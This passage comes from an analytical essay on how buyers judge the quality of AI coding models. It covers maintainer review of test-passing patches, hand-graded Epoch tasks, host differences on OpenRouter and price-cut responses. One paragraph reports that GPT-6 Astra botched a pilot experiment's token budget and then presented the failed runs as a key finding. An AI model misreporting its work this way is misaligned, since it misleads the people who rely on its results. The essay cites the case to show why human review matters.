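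The 68% figure is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. If the true figure were as low as 55%, the adjusted merge rate would rise to about 41%, still about 16 points below the test score. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, and that person's strictness may explain part of the gap there.

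METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. When maintainers checked failed patches for 27 tasks, they found valid work on only one. The audit by Aggarwal and Hu suggests that overly strict tests are more common than that. If so, the true merge rate is somewhat higher than METR's estimate.

The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human fixes had already passed a project's review, while each AI patch was a first attempt with no chance to respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. A buyer can get the same improvement by sending patches back with comments, but that takes developers' time, which the price per task doesn't include.

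### Equal test scores, different code

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder stresses that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches with functional errors. Claude Opus 4 had its patches accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though more of its failures were due only to poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

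The three strongest models are the most useful for comparing work with equal scores. The table shows how many patches passed the tests and METR's estimate of how long a task each model could complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a human developer would need.

| Model | Patches that passed | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
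| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same test scores in the first column. In the last column, Sonnet 4.5 scores four times as high as GPT-5, and GPT-5 does no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed half as many tests. METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. A buyer who compared GPT-5, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 by their test scores would have missed the difference in quality.

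I would not put much weight on the exact order, though.

The estimates require extrapolation because nearly all SWE-bench tasks are short. METR regards only the large overall drop as a firm result. With about 60 patches per model, two models' merge rates would have to differ by about 18 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. All five models are also more than a year old.

### A tie on Epoch's index

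Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on an index of general capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work. Graders scored the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model fully met the standard on any task.

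*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the grading in its account of an earlier round in October. The score is the share of requirements that the work meets, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. A score of 65% is still a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. That score also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, since the models may have met the easier requirements.

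One failure from that round shows why someone needs to read the work closely. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The experiment ran and produced a result, so a quick check would have found nothing wrong.

This is close to a direct test of the first condition, because people judged the work of two models with about the same headline score. But most of that work was not software. The October tasks included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and the models did better at coding and data analysis than at the open-ended tasks. The 17 points may therefore be weak evidence about code.

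The sample is also small. The October round included six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the tasks are weighted equally, failing one completely instead of getting a perfect result lowers a model's average by nine points, so two such tasks could produce the whole 17-point difference. If the gap between two models typically varied by 30 points from task to task, the measured difference would be compatible with a true difference of anything from about zero to 35 points.

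In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in the same comparison, both averaging 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports another test with human judges, who compared AI work on freelance projects with a professional's. They judged Claude Opus 4.8's work at least as good on 8.3% of projects and GPT-5.5's on 6.3%. Those two models also had similar scores in Artificial Analysis's coding index. So models with similar headline scores sometimes produce work of roughly equal quality.

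Buyers might also have spotted the problem from a more specific score. When Lee used only software engineering benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra fell behind Fable 5.1, 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks but was bad at software engineering. They call Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". A company that buys a model to write code should ignore the general index and compare coding scores, which may differ even when models tie on the index.

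### Twice as many changes and no more reverts

If much of the code that passes is faulty, companies that use a lot of it should run into trouble. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

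Code quality did not visibly decline. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Someone would presumably have noticed if two in five patches had been seriously broken.

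But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair it. Developers who found the surcharge missing from the postage function would probably add it and keep the rest. That repair would count as a bug fix, and by April 2026, AI use had raised bug-fix pull requests per developer about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI.

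Fast growth also makes the revert share look lower than it is. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled in a little over a year, growing about 9% a month. If every revert came three months after the original change, each month's reverts would apply to changes from a month with over a fifth fewer pull requests, and a true revert rate of 2% would appear as about 1.6%. Quick reverts cause little distortion, so this matters mainly for the faults that take longest to find.

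He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and maintainability. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. Its records don't show which model wrote each change, so even a perfect count of defects could not show whether cheaper models produce more of them.

### Much more code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (versions packaged for users).

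One might suspect that the missing releases are code that turned out not to work. Demirer and colleagues have another explanation, which is that people still have to review the code and prepare the releases, and AI has not made them much faster at it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage, let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important. Output is then

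[(*X*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Limited human time can therefore produce a gap like this even if all the code is correct.

Counting releases would not reveal hidden defects, because a release counts the same whether or not it works. Usage is a slightly better measure. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The data don't show whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't discovered them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where many coding agents are used.

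The two studies therefore contradict METR less than they seem to. METR's maintainers looked for faults in individual patches, while reverts and releases depend on what happened afterwards. Some of those faults would take a long time to have a visible effect.

### How soon a buyer would notice

The table sorts the faults by how a buyer would find them. None of these studies measured how long it takes to find a fault, so the times are rough estimates.

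| Fault | How it comes to light | Likely delay | Kind of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose code, or code that ignores the project's conventions | A developer reads the patch | Minutes, if anybody reads it | Visible on inspection |
| The patch doesn't solve the reported problem | The person who reported it tries again | Days or weeks | Experience |
| The patch breaks another feature | Users of that feature complain | Days for a popular feature, months for a rare one | Experience |
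| The code is hard to change | Later work takes longer than it should | A year or more | Experience, but hard to trace to a model |
| Wrong results for unusual inputs | Somebody with such an input checks the result | Months or never | Credence for many buyers |
| A faulty setup produces a plausible finding | Somebody repeats or closely checks the work | Often never | Credence |

Reverts and two-week follow-up fixes mostly catch the second and third kinds of fault. A company can discover these in a trial of a few weeks, and a seller whose model often produces them will probably lose customers. Neither measure helps much in detecting the last three kinds, which damage a seller's reputation slowly or not at all.

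The evidence on whether AI makes code harder to change is mixed. In a controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. He and colleagues also cite studies that found growing complexity and more shortcuts that someone will have to clean up later. By the time a team notices the problem, several models and people may have worked on the code, so it is hard to know which seller to blame.

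How soon a fault is found also depends on whether anyone reads the code, and people are reading less of it. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers now cover about 84% of pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review of public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests without traceable AI use.

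*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did. METR's maintainers could reject faulty patches because METR paid them to read every one. When nobody reads a patch, it can stay in the code until a user complains, even if it fails to solve the problem.

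## One open model sold by many hosts at different prices

Any company with enough computing power can host an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and sell access to it. Buyers can therefore compare sellers of the same model as well as different models. This part of the market most resembles Akerlof's used-car market, because many sellers offer a product under one name at public prices, and buyers can't see how each seller runs it.

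Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied these hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to them. The number of hosts grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. By then, 14 open models had at least ten hosts each. Programming made up nearly half of recent use.

Prices for the same open model varied far more than the researchers expected. Hosts with higher prices tended to produce text faster, but price was not significantly linked to the other features they measured. By contrast, in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that many list prices on AI Ping, a Chinese platform run by their own team, stayed close to the official price, while speed, context length and error handling varied more.

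Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, is a more recent example. OpenRouter's *Kimi K2.6* page has listed it at $0.58 per million input tokens and $2.44 per million output tokens, marked as 39% off, which implies full prices of $0.95 and $4. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares ten hosts, with measured speeds ranging from about 19 tokens per second to 113.

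### What a price cut brings in

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how buyers respond when one host changes its price. They compared hosts of the same model on the same day and adjusted for each host's usual popularity. The price elasticity was −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns only 1% more revenue.

Suppose a host charges $1 for a batch of tokens that costs $0.80 to produce, and sells 100 batches for a profit of $20. If it cuts the price to $0.90 and sells 112 batches, its profit falls to about $11. If it instead keeps the price at $1 and secretly cuts its cost by 10%, its profit rises to $28. With demand like this, a host gains more from a saving that buyers don't notice than from a lower price.

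That elasticity is surprisingly low for sellers of the same product. In the standard theory, a seller facing it would charge about ten times its cost, and few hosts with 20 rivals can be charging that much. The estimate covers day-to-day changes, and buyers may take longer to switch. Some may also distrust the cheapest hosts. But OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, partly on price, so buyers' own response may be even weaker than the estimate.

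### Savings and faults that buyers don't see

A host can save money through quantization, which means storing the model's parameters less precisely. A model with 671 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, takes up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and half that at 4 bits, so the host needs fewer chips. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each token. In coding work, this might cause a few more bugs, which would look just like the model's ordinary mistakes. Some hosts disclose their precision. Artificial Analysis labels one K2.6 host as using 4 bits and two as using 8.

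A host can also save memory by limiting how much text the model reads or writes. A coding agent might then lose access to a file it read earlier, or stop halfway through a patch. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes tests of several open models on many hosts, some of which cut answers off below their advertised limit. Amazon's service, reached through OpenRouter, didn't receive the setting for reasoning effort, so OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

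Faulty handling of tool calls (the model's structured requests to the harness) especially harms coding agents. If a call is malformed, the harness can report an error and the model can try again, which takes extra time and tokens. If the host's software doesn't recognise the call at all, the harness may treat the output as a final message and end the job early.

### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

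Moonshot AI received many complaints about tool calls after it released Kimi K2, and found large differences between hosts. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

The first is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. The score is twice the number of requests on which both call a tool, divided by the sum of the number on which the host's model calls one and the number on which the official model does. Because the model's output is partly random, even Moonshot's own service scores only about 84% against itself for K2-0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80% for K2-0905 and above 73% for K2 Thinking.

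Two hosts of each version fell short in November 2025. Nebius scored 50.6% on K2-0905. It called tools on 644 requests, compared with 1,274 for Moonshot, and its score implies that it missed more than 60% of Moonshot's calls. Chutes overused tools with K2 Thinking, calling them on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, nearly twice as often as Moonshot.

The second measure is the share of tool calls in the required format. The table shows it for the hosts that offered both versions, and for vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that hosts use to run models.

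| Host or program | K2-0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| Infinigence | 100% | 99.9% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Novita | 100% | 96.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |

Across all the hosts tested, the share of malformed calls ranged from zero to 28% for K2-0905 and from zero to 17% for K2 Thinking. A host could do well on one version and worse on the other. DeepInfra's score, for example, fell from 100% to 86.9%.

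Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access to Kimi, and it uses its own service as the standard for correct answers. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the newsletter that announced the results, also promotes that service as better at tool calls. But Moonshot published the test program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes its score can check much of it.

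The tables don't include prices, so they can't show whether cheaper hosts made more errors.

### Where the errors came from

Four hosts of K2-0905 scored between 72% and 73%, almost the same as SGLang. A simpler explanation than corner-cutting is that they ran standard software with a shared fault, since four companies that had each cut corners in their own way would be unlikely to get such similar scores.

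vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such faults in detail. An engineer ran Moonshot's test on vLLM and got only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. There were three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often carried on the conversation in plain text.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM stored it as a list, and Moonshot's template then pasted the list's code into the prompt.
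- vLLM expected each call to have an identifier such as "functions.search:2". If the model wrote "search:2", vLLM threw away the whole call.

After Moonshot changed its template to fix the first two problems, valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 calls still failed. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but weren't available for the current request. Moonshot's own service has a component that prevents this, which vLLM lacked. Such errors may be less common in coding, where a harness usually offers the same tools throughout a job.

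These faults didn't save the hosts any money on computing, and some came from Moonshot's own files. In *Provider Variance*, written for OpenRouter, Clark (2025) says that none of OpenRouter's hosts is believed to have lowered quality on purpose. OpenRouter has a reason to defend these hosts, because it earns a fee on the requests it passes to them, but the vLLM case fits that view. The sellers often seem to have known no more about the quality than the buyers did. Unintended faults are easier to correct than fraud, because an honest host will usually fix them once someone points them out.

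### Catching a deliberate swap

A dishonest host could sell a smaller or more heavily compressed model under the name of a better one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways for a buyer to detect the substitution.

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Models often gave the name of their family, but their answers about their size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time. A host can also instruct a model to give another identity. Earlier research had found text classifiers about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, but they were no better than guessing at distinguishing a model from its compressed version, with about half their answers correct.

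A statistical comparison of many answers worked better on larger models, but when the host replaced only a fifth of the answers, it detected the swap about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest host. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a newer test that also estimates what share of requests a seller has diverted to another model.

Compression barely changes scores on ordinary benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on the MMLU exam at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A change that no test can detect may do little harm, but the benchmarks that Cai and colleagues used have short answers, and a small loss of accuracy could matter more over hundreds of steps of coding. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

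Stronger checks need the host's cooperation. If the host reveals the probability of each token, a buyer with a copy of the model can compare those probabilities with its own, though differences in hardware and software also cause small discrepancies. Special hardware can certify which model is running, and it slowed a busy server by less than 3% in the tests. So a buyer may catch an accidental fault or a crude model swap, but probably not a careful host that swaps the model on only some requests.

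### How far publication repaired the market

Differences between hosts seem to shrink once people measure them. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes surprising differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b, which Artificial Analysis found within days of the model's release. By September, according to Clark, most hosts on OpenRouter had similar scores. Publishing the differences may have helped, but hosts also improve as they gain experience with a new model.

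OpenRouter then used such measurements to choose hosts. Its software had favoured cheap hosts, but in March 2026 it began moving hosts with unusually poor results to the back of the queue for requests that involve tools. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, reports that tool-call errors for two models, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, fell from about 8% to about 1%. If errors occur at random, an agent's chance of completing 20 steps without one is 19% at an 8% error rate and 82% at a 1% rate. For DeepSeek V3.2, errors fell by only 16%, but the score on a customer service benchmark rose from 69% to 74%.

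These before-and-after figures cover only about two days of use. They are still the best evidence that buying on price made results worse in this market, since errors fell when price counted for less. Oliva says the new method may choose hosts that cost slightly more than the cheapest. He blames faulty tool-call software more than quantization, which by itself had no measurable effect on tool calls.

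Most buyers benefit without reading any results, because the new method is the default. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation explains that buyers can turn the method off by sorting hosts by price. The error rates come from customers' own requests, so a host can't improve them by treating known test questions differently. But OpenRouter checks only whether each tool call is in a valid format and names an available tool, so a correctly formatted call that edits the wrong line passes.

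The repair also has to start again with each new model. Epoch AI found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving the recent GLM-4.6 than the older Qwen3. Moonshot has tried to shorten the repair by letting hosts test its models before release. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied K2.6, describes a broader set of checks that includes long mathematical answers and coding tasks. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers. Moonshot also promises a public leaderboard of hosts.

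Published tests have therefore led to fixes for much of what they measure, mainly errors in the format of tool calls, and mostly where someone acts on the results on the buyer's behalf. It is much less certain that they have reduced small losses of accuracy, which would matter more for hidden defects.

Even this partial repair would be harder between different models. Moonshot can test a host without knowing whether any answer is correct, because the host only has to match the official service. There is no such reference for comparing Claude with GPT. Their patches may differ and both be right, so someone has to judge the code itself. A model's maker also has a reason to pay for tests of its hosts, since buyers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Even a host that matches the official service perfectly will still produce code with the same hidden defects.

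## How buyers responded to the 2026 price cuts

Buyers who choose between hosts of the same model respond only moderately to price. Choices between different models are harder to interpret because quality changes along with price. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of three models within four weeks, which gives some idea of how strongly buyers react to price.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July in three versions: Sol, the most capable, Terra in the middle, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. On 30 July it cut Luna's price by about 80% and Terra's by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* reports that OpenAI attributed the cuts to more efficient serving, and adds that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Sol's price fell on 21 August. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026)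 describes the new price as promotional and available until at least 21 November.

Chinese models were serious competition. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running each model through Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a set of general benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $3,443, Kimi K3 cost $2,437, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $712. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and it scored just behind the leaders. After the cuts, Luna's list price was well below GLM-5.2's, though the two may not be equally capable.

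If OpenAI's costs fell as much as its prices, the cuts did not weaken its incentive to do good work, which depends on its margin. But cutting costs by 80% within three weeks of launch would be remarkable. OpenAI may instead have set Luna's first price too high, or accepted a thinner margin to keep customers.

### Nineteen days at half price

From 27 July to 14 August, OpenAI also offered Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter. Combined with the list price cuts, this meant that from 30 July customers paid 90% less for Luna and 60% less for Terra than at launch. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the promotion with the weeks before it. Prices below are in dollars per million input and output tokens.

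| Model | Price at launch | List price after the cut | Price during the promotion | Change in daily tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.60 | 13.8 times |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | $1 / $6 | 5.6 times |
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 (from 21 August) | No discount until 17 August | 1.1 times |

Sol is a useful comparison because it launched on the same day as the other two models and kept its price throughout their promotion. Its use hardly changed, so the general growth of a new model family can't explain much of the rise in theirs. When a half-price offer on Sol began on 17 August, its use jumped too.

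Customers' spending rose much less than their use. At a tenth of the price, customers used 13.8 times as many tokens and spent about 40% more. Terra's customers spent a little more than twice as much as before. Both spending figures are slightly too low because the discounts were smaller in the first three days.

Terra and Luna together went from 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens to 7.8%. OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of this gain in share came from other companies' models and the rest from OpenAI's own. Most other companies' models processed more tokens than before and lost share only because the total grew faster, though Anthropic's volume did not rise. The three-quarters figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the new use came from customers who left a rival. Much of the extra use was probably work that nobody would have given to a model at the old price.

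### Who stayed when the offer ended

More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the promotion. In the six days after it ended, about 32% of them used either model at least once, and 18% used them at least as much as before. Yet total daily token use was 38% higher than during the promotion. OpenRouter said on social media that the increase was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers.

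The share of customers who stopped and the change in daily tokens measure different things. Two in three customers stopped using the model, at least for those six days, but a few large accounts affect where the work goes more than tens of thousands of small ones do. The comparison of daily tokens also makes the later period look better than it should. A new model's use climbs over time, and the average for the promotion includes its slow first days, so use could have dropped when the offer ended and still have stayed above that average.

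The 32% figure may be too low for occasional users. A customer who uses Luna on one day in ten, at random, has an 86% chance of appearing during the 19-day promotion but only a 47% chance of appearing in the six days afterwards. About half of these customers would seem to have left even if none of them had changed their behaviour.

A more basic problem is that customers who stayed were not paying the old price. Luna's price doubled when the promotion ended, but it was still 80% below the launch price of $1 per million input tokens. The data therefore don't show how many customers would have kept Luna at the launch price.

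Buyers' responses to promotions are generally weak evidence of their lasting choices. Trying a model at half price costs little, and a developer can send it a batch of work that would otherwise have waited. A company choosing a model for the next year has to consider what happens when the offer expires and whether the model's code will keep working. Buyers could not have learned much about hidden defects in 19 days. OpenRouter, which earns a fee on sales, also has an interest in showing sellers that discounts work.

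The promotion shows that many buyers will quickly try a cheaper model when the price falls far enough. That supports part of the second condition, that buyers respond to price. It doesn't show that they accept worse code in return, because OpenRouter's data don't record the kind of work or its quality.

### What the wider studies measure

Three studies of earlier OpenRouter data find that low prices attracted buyers much less. But the studies measure different things, and their headline numbers are easy to confuse.

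| Study | Period | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | 2025 | Open and closed models with the same benchmark score | Open models cost 87–90% less |
| Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025 | The open and closed models that customers actually used | Closed models cost six times as much and had 80% of tokens |
| Lisk | August 2025 to February 2026 | Groups of one company's models, week by week | A price elasticity of −0.78 |

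Demirer and colleagues compare the list prices of models with the same score on the Intelligence Index, allowing for differences in age, maker and features. On that basis, an open model costs 87% less than a closed one. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer and colleagues put the difference at about 90%.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) instead weights each model's price by its use. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, and cost roughly six times as much per token as open ones. The ratio is probably lower than in the first comparison because many customers of closed companies were already using those companies' cheaper models, such as Google's Gemini Flash.

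The studies differ on how much open models were used. Nagle and Yue put open models' share of tokens at between 15% and 30% throughout the summer of 2025. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the share stayed below 30%, but their detailed results show it rising to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December. The discrepancy might come from how the studies treated free requests, since many open models had free versions. Either way, most buyers were paying a large premium for closed models.

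The elasticity of −0.78 comes from Lisk (2026), *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*. Taken literally, it means that a seller who cuts its price by 10% sells about 8% more tokens and loses about 2% of its revenue. But the estimate is for groups of models rather than individual ones, whose prices hardly changed during the 27 weeks of data. Lisk sorted each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products and used the average price of each group. That average can fall without any price cut if customers move to a cheaper model in the same group. Lisk uses the number and quality of competing products to correct for such effects. This works only if these two factors don't influence demand in other ways.

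The result also depends on a guess about the size of the market. OpenRouter records what its customers buy, but not what they might have bought elsewhere or done without. Lisk assumes the whole market is twice as large as the use he observes. If it is 1.5 times as large, the elasticity is −1.10, and if it is 2.5 times as large, it is −1.21. At three times, the model fails and implies that higher prices increase sales. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is beyond −1 and lowers it if the elasticity is between −1 and zero, so these estimates don't establish which would happen.

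At a price elasticity of −0.78, Luna's 90% discount should have raised its use about sixfold, and Terra's 60% discount should have doubled its use. The actual increases were more than twice as large. They are still consistent with the estimate, because customers can switch from one named model to another by changing a line in a settings file, and grouping the models hides some of that switching. Luna and Terra were also new, and an advertised offer attracts people who would never notice a small price change.

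Lisk's other main result is more stable. Up to February 2026, when one product's price rose, demand moved about 15 times more strongly to products of the same type, open or closed, than to those of the other type. A Claude user who wanted to save money was therefore more likely to consider GPT or Gemini than DeepSeek.

### Programmers pay more, up to a point

Coding is one of the uses where buyers care most about capability. Demirer and colleagues found that the models used for programming in late 2025 had an average Intelligence Index score of 0.51 on a scale from zero to one, the highest of any kind of work they measured. The average for translation was 0.32. Programmers also moved to better models quickly. The most used coding model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, each time soon after the new version came out.

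But 0.51 is well below the best score available at the time, which was over 0.7. And xAI advertised Grok Code Fast 1, the model that ended Anthropic's lead among programmers in August 2025, as fast and cheap. So even in 2025, many programmers accepted a less capable model if it was good enough and cost much less.

The price of a given level of capability fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly the same through 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms used the savings to buy better models, according to passages from their journal article quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The token-weighted median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year.

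*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, reports that companies pay high prices for critical work, while hobbyists and automated development jobs move to cheap models. Many open models that cost almost nothing get little use because developers don't find them reliable enough. An average price elasticity doesn't show this division. A company that uses an expensive model for its billing system and a cheap one for throwaway scripts is following the recommendation from the earlier example of models A and B.

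### The shift in 2026

At the end of 2025, buyers still seemed willing to pay more for closed models. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI then fell from 62% in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. Weekly use of these models nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, but use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold, from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion.

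In July, US companies sent about 58% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models, three times the share in mid-January, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Chinese buyers alone therefore can't account for the growth in use of these models.

The shift happened before OpenAI cut its prices, so the cuts look more like a response to it than a cause. They did not reverse it. OpenRouter processed 127 trillion tokens in the week of 7 to 13 September, of which Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes 61 trillion to Chinese models and 22 trillion to American ones. In the week ending 22 November, six Chinese models alone had 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). These national totals seem to include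 only the models at the top of the ranking, so the true Chinese share is probably higher.

The most popular models in the autumn were also cheap. Chu (2026) reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in one week of October, nearly a quarter of the total. Its predecessor, V4-Flash, had slightly more hidden failures than GPT-5.5 in SWE-Gate. A buyer who moved from GPT-5.5 to a similar model may have got more incorrect code, but the evidence is too limited to say how much more.

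How much of this work is coding is uncertain, but it must be a good deal. Programming made up nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. If that was still true in July 2026, the four American companies' closed models had at most 23 of those roughly 50 percentage points, even if people used them only for programming. More than half of the programming tokens would then have gone to other models.

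The shift is smaller in money than in tokens. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, their 23% of tokens would account for about 64% of spending. OpenRouter is also unusual because its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, and Nagle and Yue estimate that it handled about 1% of the market or less in 2025. Large companies often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and those purchases don't appear in any of these figures. The dominance of closed models on OpenRouter in 2025 was more convincing because its customers preferred them even though they could easily switch. Because switching is easier there, the rest of the market may not have moved as far in 2026.

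### Better work or old habits?

The premium that buyers paid in 2025 has two obvious explanations. Buyers may have noticed that closed models did better work than the benchmarks showed, or they may have stayed with familiar sellers because of habit, security rules and the trouble of switching. The premium rewards correct work only in the first case, where buyers can detect at least some hidden quality and sellers earn money by providing it.

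Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones with the same price and benchmark scores. GPT-4.1, for example, cost about eleven times as much as the open Qwen 235B and scored lower on both a science test and a coding test, but it had far more users. They calculate that customers could have cut spending by about 70% by switching to open models that were cheaper and scored better on the benchmarks.

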